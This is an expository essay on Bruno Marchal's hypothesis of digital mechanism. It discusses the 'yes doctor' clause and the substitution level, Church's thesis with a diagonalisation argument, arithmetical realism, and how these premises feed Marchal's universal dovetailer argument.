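# Bruno Marchal's definition of digital mechanism: "yes doctor", the substitution level and arithmetical realism

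## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

Digital mechanism is the hypothesis that a person could survive having their brain replaced by a computer, provided that the computer copied the brain in enough detail. Bruno Marchal, a researcher at IRIDIA, an artificial intelligence institute at the Free University of Brussels, has published on it since 1988 and usually shortens it to "comp". He often introduces it with a choice that a patient might face. In the version in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2018), you have terminal brain cancer, and your doctor offers to measure the strengths of the connections between your neurons, destroy your brain and install a computer whose program starts from those measurements. Would you agree, expecting to survive? If that copy seems too crude, the doctor can offer an emulation of every atom in your brain, with its chemical and electrical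 properties. If you still refuse, the doctor can offer a quantum mechanical simulation of the particles inside the atoms. Standish writes that anyone who says yes at any point is affirming computationalism.

In Marchal's own definition, that yes is only one part of three. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, the text of an invited talk in Amsterdam, defines comp as the conjunction of these assumptions:

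1. The "yes doctor" clause: at some level of description, a doctor could exchange my parts for correctly working digital ones and I would notice no change in my experience.
2. Church's thesis: whatever any step-by-step method can compute, a Turing machine can compute too, and so can any universal machine.
3. Arithmetical realism: statements about natural numbers, such as "1+1=2" or "this program will stop", are true or false independently of people and of the physical universe.

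Marchal calls the level in the first clause the substitution level. Comp is a conjunction, so anyone who rejects one clause rejects comp. The first clause is an assumption about minds, Church's thesis belongs to the theory of computation, and arithmetical realism is a position in the philosophy of mathematics. A patient could therefore have the operation, be satisfied with the result, and still not accept comp, for instance because they think mathematical truth depends on human proofs.

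### Machines, emulation and two diaries

A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer. It has a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and as much tape as it needs. Most such machines carry out a single fixed procedure, but a universal machine can simulate any other machine, given a description of that machine and its input. A laptop is universal if one ignores its memory limits. Marchal's usual example is the programming language FORTRAN, and under Church's thesis the choice of language makes no difference to what one can compute.

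Marchal uses "emulate" to mean simulating a machine exactly, ignoring computation time. Exact simulation requires more than producing the same answers. Two programs can print the same list of prime numbers and work in entirely different ways, and a patient presumably wants the new brain to reproduce the workings of the old one as well as its outward behaviour. *Free Agency and Determinism*, a paper on free will, raises this issue with the example of a computer that reproduces a cook's choice of breakfast. According to the paper, the universal machines in standard textbooks simulate other machines step by step, but whether every universal machine must do so is a further question. Marchal states Church's thesis in terms of the functions that machines compute. He adds that universal machines can also compute those functions by following similar algorithms, and he relies on this addition when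 he speaks of emulation.

The last two terms are the first-person and third-person views. Suppose that a machine in Brussels scans a traveller, erases the body, and sends the description by radio to Helsinki, where another machine rebuilds the traveller out of local organic material. An outside observer keeps a diary, and the traveller carries another, which the machines destroy and rebuild along with its owner. Marchal defines the third-person view as the content of the observer's diary and the first-person view as the content of the traveller's. For a simple trip, the two agree. If the machine in Helsinki waits a year before rebuilding the traveller, the observer records the delay, but the traveller, who steps out of a windowless box, can't know about it and doesn't record it. The distinction therefore depends only on what each party could report and requires no theory of what experience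 is.

### How the wording developed

Marchal traces his interest in the question to a school in Brussels in 1963, when he was eight, and to a fear of death. He tells the story in *The Amoeba's Secret* (Marchal 2023), a partly autobiographical book that he finished in 2001 and Russell Standish and Kim Jones later translated into English. His publications began much later, and his own list of them includes two papers on minds and machines from 1988 and "Mechanism and Personal Identity" from 1991. Standish credits one of the 1988 papers with the argument that computationalism conflicts with materialism, and the 1991 paper with the program that runs all programs. Both ideas are thus older than the three-part definition of 2004.

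The first long treatment was "Conscience et Mécanisme" ("Consciousness and Mechanism"), a thesis that Marchal wrote for Brussels and dates sometimes to 1994 and sometimes to 1995. He never defended it there, as Marchal (2004) says in *Conscience et Mecanisme*, a message to a mailing list. By his description, the text has nine main sections. In the first seven, he develops a theory of consciousness from the computationalist hypothesis. In the last two, he applies that theory to the mind-body problem and concludes that physics depends on the psychology of machines.

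In 1998 he defended a doctoral thesis at Lille instead, "Calculabilité, Physique et Cognition" ("Computability, Physics and Cognition"), which won a university research prize from the newspaper *Le Monde*. Marchal calls it a concise presentation of the last two Brussels sections. He could leave out the other seven because he now defined a machine's psychology as whatever the machine can correctly state about itself, but this left the hypothesis without a worked-out account of awareness. In the 2004 paper, he concedes in passing that the "yes doctor" clause borrows some folk psychology, or "grand-mother psychology", when it refers to a person being aware of a change.

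In 1998, the year of the Lille defence, the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye published a popular account in Pour la Science that gives a rather different list of premises. It begins with a Monsieur Martin, who in 2098 already has an artificial heart, lung and kidney. His doctor reprograms his brain, neuron by neuron, into a computer that fits inside his skull, and he goes home feeling no great change. The hospital then finds that the old brain was healthy. The doctor puts it into an artificial body identical to Martin's, and this second Martin also goes home, where he meets his double.

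Delahaye attributes three assumptions to Marchal: digital mechanism, functionalism and arithmetical realism. Digital mechanism here is the claim that at some level of detail we are programs. Functionalism is the claim that replacing a machine's components with functionally equivalent ones does not change its nature, so a mind does not really depend on what realises it. Delahaye does not list Church's thesis. He can do without it because he stipulates that the machines in question are like present-day computers, which reduce every calculation to operations on zeros and ones.

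Marchal's 2004 definition no longer lists functionalism separately. The "yes doctor" clause covers it by assuming that a functionally correct replacement leaves experience unchanged. Church's thesis now has its own clause, which replaces a stipulation about one kind of computer with a general claim about everything that step-by-step methods can compute. The wording of arithmetical realism also changed. In Delahaye's version, whole numbers and programs *exist* independently of the physical world, whereas Marchal in 2004 assumes that arithmetical statements are *true* independently of it. He distinguishes this from the much stronger doctrine that only numbers and their relations exist. Some of these differences may come from Delahaye, who was simplifying for general readers.

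*The Amoeba's Secret* has the loosest wording. Marchal suggests there that we might be machines in the sense that no part of the body is privileged for functional replacement. We can survive with an artificial heart or kidney, and on this view the same goes for any other part, as long as the replacement is fine-grained enough. This wording is easy to grasp and treats the brain as one more replaceable organ. But an artificial kidney does not have to be digital, and Marchal's later reasoning depends on a digital replacement, since only then can one copy the description, send it by radio or run it on another machine. The 2004 wording includes the word "digital". It also replaces survival with a slightly more definite criterion, that the patient would not be aware of any change.

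The premise seems to have changed little after 2004. IRIDIA (2013) announced a seminar at which Marchal would set out the mind-body problem under a mechanist assumption that he called precise and "logically very weak". In the logician's sense, a weak assumption rules out little, which is an advantage for someone who wants to prove things from it. This description is broadly consistent with the 2004 paper, where he says that he is adopting a *stronger*, digital version of mechanism. Comp is stronger than the general idea that we are machines of some sort, but weak among digital versions because it sets no limit on how fine the substitution level may be.

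Two years later, a journal paper on "universal numbers" (Marchal, 2015) again derives a physics on the condition that "we assume computationalism in cognitive science". *The theology of numbers* (Marchal, 2015), the abstract of a talk from April of the same year, also rests all its conclusions on the digital mechanist hypothesis. Marchal was developing the mathematics built on this premise rather than the premise itself. When he announced the journal paper in *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics* (Marchal, 2015), he described it as his first explanation of Eric Vandenbussche's solution to an open problem from the Lille thesis.

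### A working hypothesis

Philosophers have argued over whether people are machines since before Descartes. In 2004 Marchal took mechanism as a working hypothesis and looked for its logical consequences, without arguing for or against it. In *The Amoeba's Secret* he remarks that this approach seems, rather curiously, to be original, because the existing literature consists of arguments for one side or the other. He thinks mechanism leaves the mind-body problem open, though he says many people take it to be a solution. In his view it changes the form of the problem, so that a mechanist has to explain why there appears to be a material world at all.

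A reader who dislikes the conclusion must therefore either reject an assumption or find a mistake in the reasoning. Marchal accepts that a convinced materialist may read his work as a refutation of mechanism, though he thinks this would be awkward, since most materialists are mechanists. Delahaye likewise says that anyone who finds the conclusion incredible must give up at least one of the premises. Many people give up mechanism, but Pour la Science suggests that arithmetical realism may be the premise to reject.

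The hypothesis itself could also be refuted, either by a contradiction or by a mismatch with observation. Marchal thinks it not unreasonable to expect an outright contradiction, but he warns against mistaking strangeness for one, given how strange quantum physics already is. If comp determines what the laws of physics must be, those laws can be compared with the ones physicists have found. A mismatch would count against comp only to the extent that the derivation of those laws is sound.

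However, no experiment could prove comp. If a machine scanned someone in Brussels without erasing the body and built a copy in Amsterdam, the copy would be sure it had made the journey. But it could never persuade the original, who would have stayed in Brussels and felt nothing. This is partly why Marchal describes consent to the operation as an act of faith.

Marchal keeps his philosophical opinions private and is neutral about mechanism when he adopts it as a premise, but he is less neutral once he has compared its consequences with quantum mechanics. He writes in *The Amoeba's Secret* that his results make mechanism plausible, and in 2004 he wrote that one test already confirms it, though without proving it.

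### The argument that uses the definition

Marchal calls his argument from comp the universal dovetailer argument, and in 2004 he sets it out in eight steps. The early steps use only the "yes doctor" clause. If I survive a digital replacement at the right level, I also survive teleportation from Brussels to Helsinki. Since one can copy a digital description, two machines can also rebuild me in Washington and Moscow at once. An observer can predict this, but I cannot tell beforehand which city my diary will name, and Marchal gives each a probability of one half. He argues that the odds stay the same if one of the copies appears late, or if the original remains in Brussels. He then moves the reconstruction inside a computer, where emulation becomes essential. Church's thesis matters most at the seventh step, which introduces the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program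 by giving each a little time in turn. In Delahaye's version it runs program 1 for a second, then programs 1 and 2 for a second each, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on forever. If a universe were large enough for the dovetailer to run forever, the dovetailer would pass through my present state infinitely often, and what I should expect to see next would depend on a measure, or weighting, over all the computations that pass through that state. Physics would be the study of that measure. Arithmetical realism enters at the last step, where Marchal removes the physical computer. He argues, as the philosopher Tim Maudlin did independently in 1989, that a computationalist cannot tie experience to the physical activity of a particular machine. That leaves arithmetic, in which true statements of the form "there is a number with such and such a checkable property", known as sigma-1 sentences, already describe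 everything the dovetailer does.

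## Saying yes to the doctor, and the substitution level

The first clause of comp is named after the patient's consent, but it concerns what would happen if the operation took place. In his full wording, Marchal refers to a "functionally correct digital substitution" of "my parts (whatever I consider myself to be)", but he does not specify the level, list the parts or explain what makes a substitution correct. Most disputes about the clause concern one of these omissions.

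### There exists a level

The clause has the form ∃n S(n), where S(n) means "a digital replacement at level n succeeds". Marchal assumes that such a level exists without claiming to know what it is, although a surgeon would want to know. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who argued with him on a mailing list, quotes him in *Re* (2001) as calling the definition "a sort of admission of ignorance". Marchal added that a constructive philosopher, for whom a thing exists only if someone can produce it, should abandon comp at this point.

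The form of the claim matters most when a replacement fails. Suppose a patient smells smoke and gets up to check the oven, and her doctor first tries the crudest replacement, which copies only her outward behaviour. Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a lookup table, far larger than the observable universe, that stores a brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. With this table in place of her brain, the patient would still get up when there is smoke, but it is doubtful that she would smell anything, since the machine only looks up an entry. One could also argue that the table doesn't replace her parts at all, because nothing in it corresponds to them.

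The doctor then replaces each neuron with a device that sends the same signals to its neighbours. If that fails too, she can go down to molecules. Aaronson suggests that the wiring of the brain, the strengths of its synapses and approximate levels of neurotransmitters may not be enough, and that a copy might need the internal states of the neurons or the configurations of their sodium-ion channels. Marchal also allows for a level below that, the quantum state of the brain, where the replacement could be a Turing machine that calculates how the state evolves.

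Suppose the patient with artificial neurons reports that smoke no longer smells of anything. S(n) is then false for neurons, but ∃n S(n) may still be true, because a molecular copy might work. To refute the clause, one would have to show that S(n) is false for *every* n, which would be the case if experience depended on a process that no digital machine could emulate. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed such a process, in which microtubules inside neurons respond to uncomputable effects of quantum gravity. In *Re*, another mailing-list message, Marchal (2005) says this is the only theory he knows of that contradicts comp in this way.

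The clause would also be false if a digital machine could emulate every process in the brain and still have no experience. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* discusses both possibilities. Algorithms might fail to capture some property of experience, or metabolism and other bodily regulation might matter in themselves, so a simulation would lack something even if it performed a similar function. The paper adds that this physical difference alone does not show that consciousness requires biology.

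Marchal also seems to assume that if substitution works at one level, it works at every finer level. In his teleportation example, the traveller is scanned at the substitution level or below it. If he is right, a doctor who is unsure of the level should choose a finer one, since unnecessary detail only takes more computing power.

### From the skull to the galaxy

The parenthesis "whatever I consider myself to be" lets the patient decide how much the doctor must copy. Marchal first assumes that copying the brain in the skull is enough. He later drops this assumption and speaks of a generalised brain, which includes whatever a machine must emulate for the person to survive. A patient who thinks her hormones or gut are part of her mind can include them. Marchal says his argument would still work if the generalised brain were the whole Milky Way, or even the entire universe, provided that a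 digital machine could emulate the universe perfectly.

Nobody could perform that operation, and if the whole universe had to be replaced, there would be no doctor outside it to do so. Marchal can still allow such cases because the universal dovetailer runs programs that emulate galaxies. Delahaye, by contrast, argues in Pour la Science (1998) that the machine need not simulate the surroundings at all, since the right nerve impulses from the sense organs would produce the same sensations.

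One might object that the clause is now empty, since a believer can respond to any failure by asking for a finer copy or a larger brain. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* makes a related complaint about computationalism in general. However precise a measurement is, opponents can say a finer one would reveal a continuum, and supporters can say it would reveal discrete processes. The paper concludes that computationalism can be neither proved nor refuted and remains a matter of faith.

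Marchal treats the lack of a bound as a strength. Brent Meeker, another member of the list, complained that the theory required the substitution level to include a sample of the environment. Marchal (2019) agreed, but replied that this made his hypothesis weaker than the usual ones, which assume a high level such as the network of neurons. Anything he proves from his hypothesis, he argued, therefore also holds under the usual ones. He wrote that his reasoning would work even if the level were that of string theory applied to the whole universe, with 10^(10^100) correct decimals.

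I think this answers the charge of logical emptiness, since the clause still excludes Penrose's theory and any view on which digital machines have no experience. It is less reassuring for a patient, because Marchal concedes in the same message that if the only possible artificial brain were the entire physical universe, mechanism would be false for all practical purposes. He thinks that evolution, molecular biology and quantum physics are evidence against such a low level. That evidence supports a stronger hypothesis than the one in his definition, which sets no limit on how low the level can be.

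### What makes a replacement correct

In a 2011 discussion, Craig Weinberg argued that we don't know which functions of a neuron matter to consciousness. His example was that a fluorescent tube can replace a burning log for light but not for heat. His correspondent, Mazer (2011), in *RE*, proposed a test based on what crosses the neuron's boundary. An artificial neuron would have to release the same neurotransmitters at the same times, perhaps from a supply refilled by tiny robots, but it could use simulated genes instead of DNA. Mazer compared the neuron to a robot whose limbs respond to the movement of water in a hidden tank. If a good enough simulation replaced the tank, the limbs would move as before.

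Weinberg rejected the separation between what a neuron does and what it is made of. He considered molecular structure part of the organisation that a copy would have to preserve. Mazer's test leaves this worry open, because it guarantees only that the other neurons and the muscles behave normally, not that experience stays the same. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason to think it does, arguing that having a mind depends on a system's pattern of causal organisation, which a computation can specify.

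Marchal gives no test of correctness. If "correct" meant "such that experience is preserved", the clause would be close to a tautology, and he risks this when he says that the machine in Helsinki rebuilds the traveller correctly "by definition of comp". It is better to read correctness as relative to the level of description. A replacement at level n is then correct if it reproduces everything that a description at level n includes, and the clause makes the substantial claim that for some n this is enough to preserve experience. The replacement must also emulate the workings of the original, not just match its results. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving and reviving people, makes the same distinction.

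### Changes that nobody notices

"I would not be aware of any experiential change" is weaker than "my experience would not change". Colours might look slightly duller after the operation without the patient noticing, particularly since the new brain would also supply her memories of how they used to look. A series of operations could then take away much of her experience without her noticing. Taken literally, the wording would even count the operation as a success if the patient died on the table, since she wouldn't be aware of any change.

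These are difficulties with the wording, and I don't know of a published critic who raises them against Marchal. The one about death is easy to fix, because he often uses "survive" instead. In 2005 he summarised comp as saying that there is a level at which "I survive classical digital uploading". I therefore read the clause as requiring that someone wakes up and notices no difference.

An unnoticed dulling of experience is harder to rule out. Mazer asked Weinberg whether, if functional equivalents replaced the neurons one at a time, the felt quality of experience could change while the person kept insisting that nothing had happened. Mazer cited Chalmers, who finds this implausible because the person would be so badly wrong about their own experience. Weinberg thought the process might resemble dementia, with connections between aspects of the self gradually weakening. But we would then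 expect the person's behaviour to change too, and the thought experiment assumes that it doesn't.

The weaker wording may be enough for Marchal's argument, which uses only what the traveller could write in the diary. A change the traveller can't notice wouldn't appear there. But a patient who cares about the colours themselves has reason to ask for the stronger wording.

### A bet on the level

Marchal has two reasons for saying that nobody can know the substitution level. The simpler one is that testimony can't settle the matter, as with the copy in Amsterdam who could not persuade the original in Brussels. Destroying the original does not help, because a copy that behaved exactly like the patient would claim to have survived even if the patient had died. In an exchange with John Clark, Marchal (2019) wrote that the copy might act just like him even though he had died. The patient therefore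 has to trust that mechanism is true, that the doctor has chosen the right level and that the doctor is competent.

Clark replied that we have all had this operation already. He argued that your brain's atoms are different from those of a year ago, so if you survived that replacement, you have no reason to fear the next. This is good evidence that survival does not depend on keeping particular atoms. But the body replaces atoms with others of the same kind, through its own processes, so it is little evidence that you would survive having them replaced with a computer. Marchal made a similar point about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, though he agreed that the mind is very unlikely to depend on them. Clark accepted that nobody could prove mechanism, but said that you don't need a proof to say yes.

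His other reason comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In the 2004 paper, Marchal reports a consensus, without naming anyone, that if we are consistent machines we cannot know which machine we are. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967). John Lucas had used Gödel to argue that minds are not machines, and Benacerraf replied that the theorems leave open the possibility that I am a machine but cannot find out which one.

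Suppose that I can prove exactly the same arithmetical statements as a certain machine M, that I can prove that I am M, and that I never prove anything false. Then I can prove that M is consistent. But I am M, so M can prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for any consistent machine that can prove enough arithmetic. The logician William Reinhardt later showed, in a formal theory of knowledge, that "there is a particular machine that I know I am" leads to a contradiction. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that "I know that I am some machine" does not.

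The result assumes that I can vouch for my own correctness. Without that assumption, a machine can have a complete and accurate description of itself. Marchal gives the example of a duplicating machine that, when applied to its own description, produces that description again. However, such a machine can't prove that the thing described makes no mistakes.

A substitution level is also different from a program. If I knew the right level and had a perfect scan of my brain at that level, I could read off my program. If I also trusted my own reasoning, I would run into Gödel's theorem, which limits what I can prove but not what I can learn from empirical evidence such as a scan. If I accepted the scan as a new premise and concluded that the program in it was consistent, I could prove something that the scanned machine could not, so the scan would tell me which machine I was before I accepted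 it. The theorem also doesn't prevent the doctor, who is somebody else, from studying my program and proving things about it.

Schmidhuber was also unpersuaded. He asked Marchal to point him to a proof that the level is unknowable, "not to its informal description", and suggested that the lowest possible level would surely do. One could run every universe computable in the limit, and if ours were among them, the construction would work. This is a fair point, but running them all would not tell anyone which universe was ours. Standish similarly concludes from the universal dovetailer that you can't tell which program is you.

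Neither reason prevents a doctor from having good evidence for a level, so "unknowable" is probably too strong unless knowledge requires proof. In the same 2004 paper, Marchal follows Plato's *Theaetetus* and defines knowledge as correct belief. By that definition, a doctor who believes in the right level knows it. But when Marchal formalises the idea, he counts as beliefs only what a machine can prove, so the doctor would need a proof. Marchal still allows us to bet on a level and reason on the assumption that the bet is correct.

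### Monsieur Martin's other brain

A successful operation might still produce only a copy of the patient. Delahaye's story ends up with two Monsieur Martins, one with a computer in his skull and the other with the original brain. The first Martin's limbs and other organs were already artificial, so the second has the only original part left. Pour la Science asks which of them is the double of the other.

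If the hospital had thrown the old brain away, the first man would have gone home to the same family with the same memories, and most people who accept the operation would have called it a success. It is strange for his survival to depend on what was in a jar across town, which counts against saying that the second man is Martin and the first was a copy all along. Yet the two men can't both be identical to Martin, because they are not identical to each other. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concluded from cases like this that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not identity. Martin has that continuity with both men.

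Marchal's clause fits this view fairly well, since each man would notice no change. Robert Nozick held instead that a later person is me if that person continues me more closely than anyone else does. Marchal says that comp is incompatible with measuring closeness by continuity in space and time. Someone who thinks that survival requires the original brain must therefore say that replacement fails at every level. That is a consistent reason to reject comp, but it does not show that those who accept comp contradict themselves.

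### Quantum states

Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no procedure can make an exact second copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. If the substitution level were so low that the copy had to reproduce the patient's exact quantum state, the doctor could not scan the patient and write down that state.

Marchal replies that a Turing machine can still emulate a quantum computation, and that the machine's state can be copied any number of times. The emulation may be exponentially slower, but the person inside it would not notice the delay. This reply is correct, but it shows only that a suitable digital state exists. A doctor would also need a way to obtain that state from a particular brain. Marchal seems aware of this, since he says that the scan in his teleportation story might be at the right level by chance. The later steps of his argument require only that the state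 exists, because the dovetailer generates every digital state without scanning anyone.

Aaronson asks whether brains have a "clean digital abstraction layer", a description that someone could obtain without destroying the system and that would predict its behaviour very well, apart from well-understood random noise. A Geiger counter has such a layer, since two counters will click at different moments but the statistics of their clicks will match. Aaronson thinks it is an open question whether an animal brain has one, even though he sees no evidence that it processes information non-classically, because the data needed might be impossible to collect without irreparable damage.

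So far, this is only an obstacle to the operation. But Aaronson also explores the idea that consciousness requires a system to keep irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into permanent records. A digital emulation with a clean abstraction layer would then have no experience, however slowly and accurately it ran. Marchal's reply about emulation does not address this idea, which would make the clause false if it were correct. Aaronson says he does not know whether it is correct, and values it mainly because it would resolve many puzzles, such as whether to let someone kill you after emailing your description to Mars. On this view you should refuse, because the copy's microscopic state would have no direct causal link to yours.

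### Brains without layers

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed in 2025 that brains compute differently from digital computers, and they summarise the proposal in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). Brains mix discrete events, such as a neuron firing, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and limits on energy shape what they can do. Brains also have no clean division between software and hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the brain's scales as "so densely coupled that changing activity at one scale alters the entire computation".

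If so, a copy that includes only neurons and their connections will probably fail, because it leaves out processes that affect the computation. But the clause does not require a clean division. A replacement could include ion channels, circuits, electric fields, metabolism and all the couplings between them. This would require enormous resources, and engineers would much prefer a level they could copy while ignoring everything below it. Anders Sandberg, whom *Sims and Vulnerability* quotes, lists this "scale separation" among the facts on which the feasibility of brain emulation depends, but comp does not require it.

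A digital copy can only approximate the continuous part of the computation, and the approximation may not be good enough. The blog SelfAwarePatterns points out that we listen to digital versions of analogue recordings all the time. Brains are noisy and never do the same thing twice in quite the same way, so a digital copy only has to keep its rounding errors below that noise. A commenter objected that a recording is static, while a brain is a process. In a process, small errors can grow until the copy does something the original would not have done. But the brain's own noise can grow in the same way, so it would be unreasonable to expect the copy to match one particular run.

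Milinkovic and Aru also raise an objection that a finer copy would not answer. They write that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate", and that present AI systems largely simulate functions, whereas brains compute in physical time. If consciousness depends on that, a conventional digital replacement would fail at every level, and the clause would be false. SelfAwarePatterns replies that software is a configuration of hardware, so a running program is also a physical process. That is true, but the processor running an emulated brain might still have the wrong physical organisation. The summary says only conditionally that consciousness depends on this organisation, and the brain's lack of clean layers does not establish that it does. Milinkovic and Aru don't insist on living tissue, so a patient who agreed with them could accept an artificial brain with the right organisation and still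 refuse a digital one.

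## Church's thesis and arithmetical realism

Someone might accept an artificial brain but refuse a digital one, so the first clause of comp needs a clear meaning for "digital". Church's thesis provides it: in Marchal's 2004 wording, all digital universal machines can compute the same functions of natural numbers. Computers may differ in speed, memory and price, but a replacement brain that can run on one universal machine can run on any of them. If some future kind of computer could compute things that a laptop never could, the operation might succeed in a hospital that had one and fail in a hospital that used laptops.

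Turing machines, Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and most programming languages provably compute the same functions. The thesis goes further, because it covers every method that a person could follow step by step, including methods that nobody has thought of. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) collects conflicting views on whether anyone could prove it. The logician Stephen Kleene, who first called it a thesis, thought a proof was impossible, because the thesis equates a vague intuitive notion with a precise one. Gödel reportedly thought that one might write down axioms for effective calculation and argue from those.

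In *Gödel's Miracle and Why Conventionalism makes no sense in Computer Science*, Marchal (2020) opposes avoiding the question by treating the thesis as a mere definition of "computable". A definition can't be false, but the thesis would be false if there were even one step-by-step method that no Turing machine could match.

### A list that no machine can write

The obvious way to look for such a method is a diagonal argument, which takes a list of functions and constructs a new one that differs from each of them somewhere. According to the 2004 paper, Kleene adopted the name "Church's thesis" only after convincing himself that this strategy fails. Marchal explains why it fails using an imaginary programming language, T-Fortran.

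A function is *total* if it has a value for every natural number. Suppose that every T-Fortran program computes a total function, and that every total computable function has a T-Fortran program. A machine can list the programs by length, and alphabetically within each length, as P0, P1, P2 and so on. Now define a function g:

g(n) = Pn(n) + 1

If P0 gives 5 for input 0, P1 gives 0 for input 1, and P2 gives 7 for input 2, then g begins 6, 1, 8. To compute g(n), one generates the list as far as Pn, runs Pn on n and adds 1. Pn always stops, so g is total and computable, and some T-Fortran program Pk must compute it. Then g(k) = Pk(k), because Pk computes g, but g(k) = Pk(k) + 1 by definition. This implies 0 = 1, so T-Fortran can't exist.

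When Marchal repeated this argument on the mailing list in 2020, another member, Bruce Kellett, objected that Marchal had not shown g to be missing from the list. But g has to be on the list, which by assumption contains every total computable function, and the contradiction follows from that. Brent Meeker made a better point, that a proof by contradiction doesn't establish which premise to give up. The premises here are that the list contains only total functions, that it contains all the computable ones, and that a machine can write it. Any two can hold together. A language in which every loop has a limit fixed in advance can define only total functions, but not all the computable ones. The complete list of programs for total functions exists, at least in classical mathematics, but no machine can write it.

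The first premise fails for FORTRAN, because some FORTRAN programs never stop on some inputs and so have no value there. One can still write a FORTRAN program for g, with some number k. When it runs on k, it has to find the output of program k on k, which means running itself on the same input, and so on forever. The equation g(k) = g(k) + 1 then leads to no contradiction, because g(k) has no value to subtract from both sides.

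If a machine could tell which FORTRAN programs compute total functions, it could cross out the others and list exactly the total computable functions, which diagonalization shows to be impossible. So no machine can make this distinction in every case. Any theory that has mechanically checkable proofs and proves nothing false must also leave some of these questions undecided, because otherwise a machine could find every answer by searching the theory's proofs. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The universal dovetailer has to alternate between programs because it can't remove the ones that never stop beforehand, and it would get stuck if it ran programs one after another.

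Marchal follows the philosopher Judson Webb in treating incompleteness as a confirmation of Church's thesis. Diagonalisation would have been a very general way to refute the thesis, and it fails. This confirms the thesis only mildly, because a counterexample could still come from somewhere else.

### What the thesis leaves to the first clause

Church's thesis doesn't entail that every physical process is computable. Boker and Dershowitz distinguish a mathematical version, about what a person can compute by working systematically with pencil and paper, from a physical version, which also lets the person use any physical device. Both versions concern functions that people can compute for their own purposes, not whatever natural systems may calculate "for their own, internal consumption".

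For example, if radioactive decay is truly random, an endless record of a Geiger counter's clicks would almost certainly not match the output of any program. The thesis would still hold, because nobody could use the counter to work out the values of a particular uncomputable function. Penrose's theory of the brain, which would refute comp, is also compatible with the mathematical version of the thesis, because a flash of insight does not count as a step in a set of instructions.

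The "yes doctor" clause therefore carries the burden for the brain. Church's thesis adds only that "computable" means the same thing in every hospital.

### Truths that depend on nobody

Arithmetical realism is the view that arithmetical truth doesn't depend on people or the universe. This is easy to accept for "1+1=2", but in 2004 Marchal also applied it to statements that checking might never settle, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. We can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, but if the conjecture is true, the checking never ends.

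The Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to a statement about natural numbers, illustrates what arithmetical realism claims. In 2018 Marchal could still cite it as an open question. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it on 20 November 2026, working with the company's internal Claude models. An arithmetical realist says that it was already true in 2018, and would have been true even if nobody had ever evolved to prove it. Someone who thinks that mathematical truth consists in having a proof would say that nothing yet made it true in 2018.

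An arithmetical realist can believe that other things exist, such as electrons or infinite sets. Marchal gives the name AR+ to the stronger doctrine that only numbers and their relations exist. He leaves it out of comp with good reason, since making it a premise would mean assuming much of his conclusion. He remarks in a note that for anyone who also accepts AR+, the reduction of physics to number theory is inescapable.

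Philosophers also distinguish realism about truths from realism about objects. Gaifman's *On Ontology and Realism in Mathematics* (2012) compares positions by which mathematical questions are factual according to each, an approach associated with Michael Dummett. By that measure, Marchal is a realist about every question of arithmetic and is not committed on questions about sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* defines platonism in the usual sense as the view that abstract mathematical objects exist independently of us.

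### Three wordings

Marchal has since described arithmetical realism in other ways. In October 2006, Peter Jones, who posted to the list as "1Z", objected that comp must include Platonism. Marchal (2006) answered in *Numbers, Machine and Father Ted* that he needed only the belief that classical logic is sound for arithmetic. He explained this as the belief that arithmetical propositions are true or false, and added "Excluded middle applies". The law of excluded middle says that "A or not A" holds for every statement A. Marchal (2018) again gave excluded middle as his shortest definition, but said that he used only "sigma_1 realism", the view that a program we run either stops or doesn't, assuming that no asteroid strikes and memory doesn't run out.

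The 2004 wording implies the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", given the usual meanings of "or" and "not", but the converse fails. Consider someone who thinks that an arithmetical statement is true if the standard axioms prove it and false if they refute it. The axioms prove "A or not A" for every A, so this person accepts excluded middle. But if the axioms are consistent, then by Gödel's theorem there is a statement they neither prove nor refute, and this person has to say that it is neither true nor false. "A or not A" is therefore weaker than the claim that A has a truth value, although Marchal's gloss treats them as the same. Nor does it imply that arithmetical truth is independent of people.

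The 2018 version also covers fewer statements. A sigma-1 sentence says that some number has a property that a machine can check. An example, adapted from an equation Marchal uses, is that there are positive whole numbers x and y for which x² − 61y² = 1. A search would confirm this on reaching x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Goldbach's conjecture says that no even number is a counterexample, which is the denial of a sigma-1 sentence, so sigma-1 realism covers it too. But "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2" says that *for every* number there is a larger pair, and excluded middle for sigma-1 sentences doesn't extend to statements of that form. It also doesn't cover the statement that a program stops on every input, so a classical mathematician who sorts all programs into total and non-total needs more than sigma-1 realism.

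The 2018 version is probably enough for the universal dovetailer, which only executes individual programs step by step. The proviso about asteroids restores some of the independence that the formula omits. Every physical computer will eventually break down, so "it never stops" can be true only of an ideal machine with unlimited time and tape.

### Whether the third clause is redundant

In the same message, Marchal called his 2004 definition redundant, saying that Church's thesis makes no sense without arithmetical realism. By 2020 he was abbreviating comp to "YD + CT", for "yes doctor" and the Church-Turing thesis. His reason was that diagonalisation fails to refute the thesis only because some programs never stop, so anyone who accepts the thesis must already accept facts about whether programs stop.

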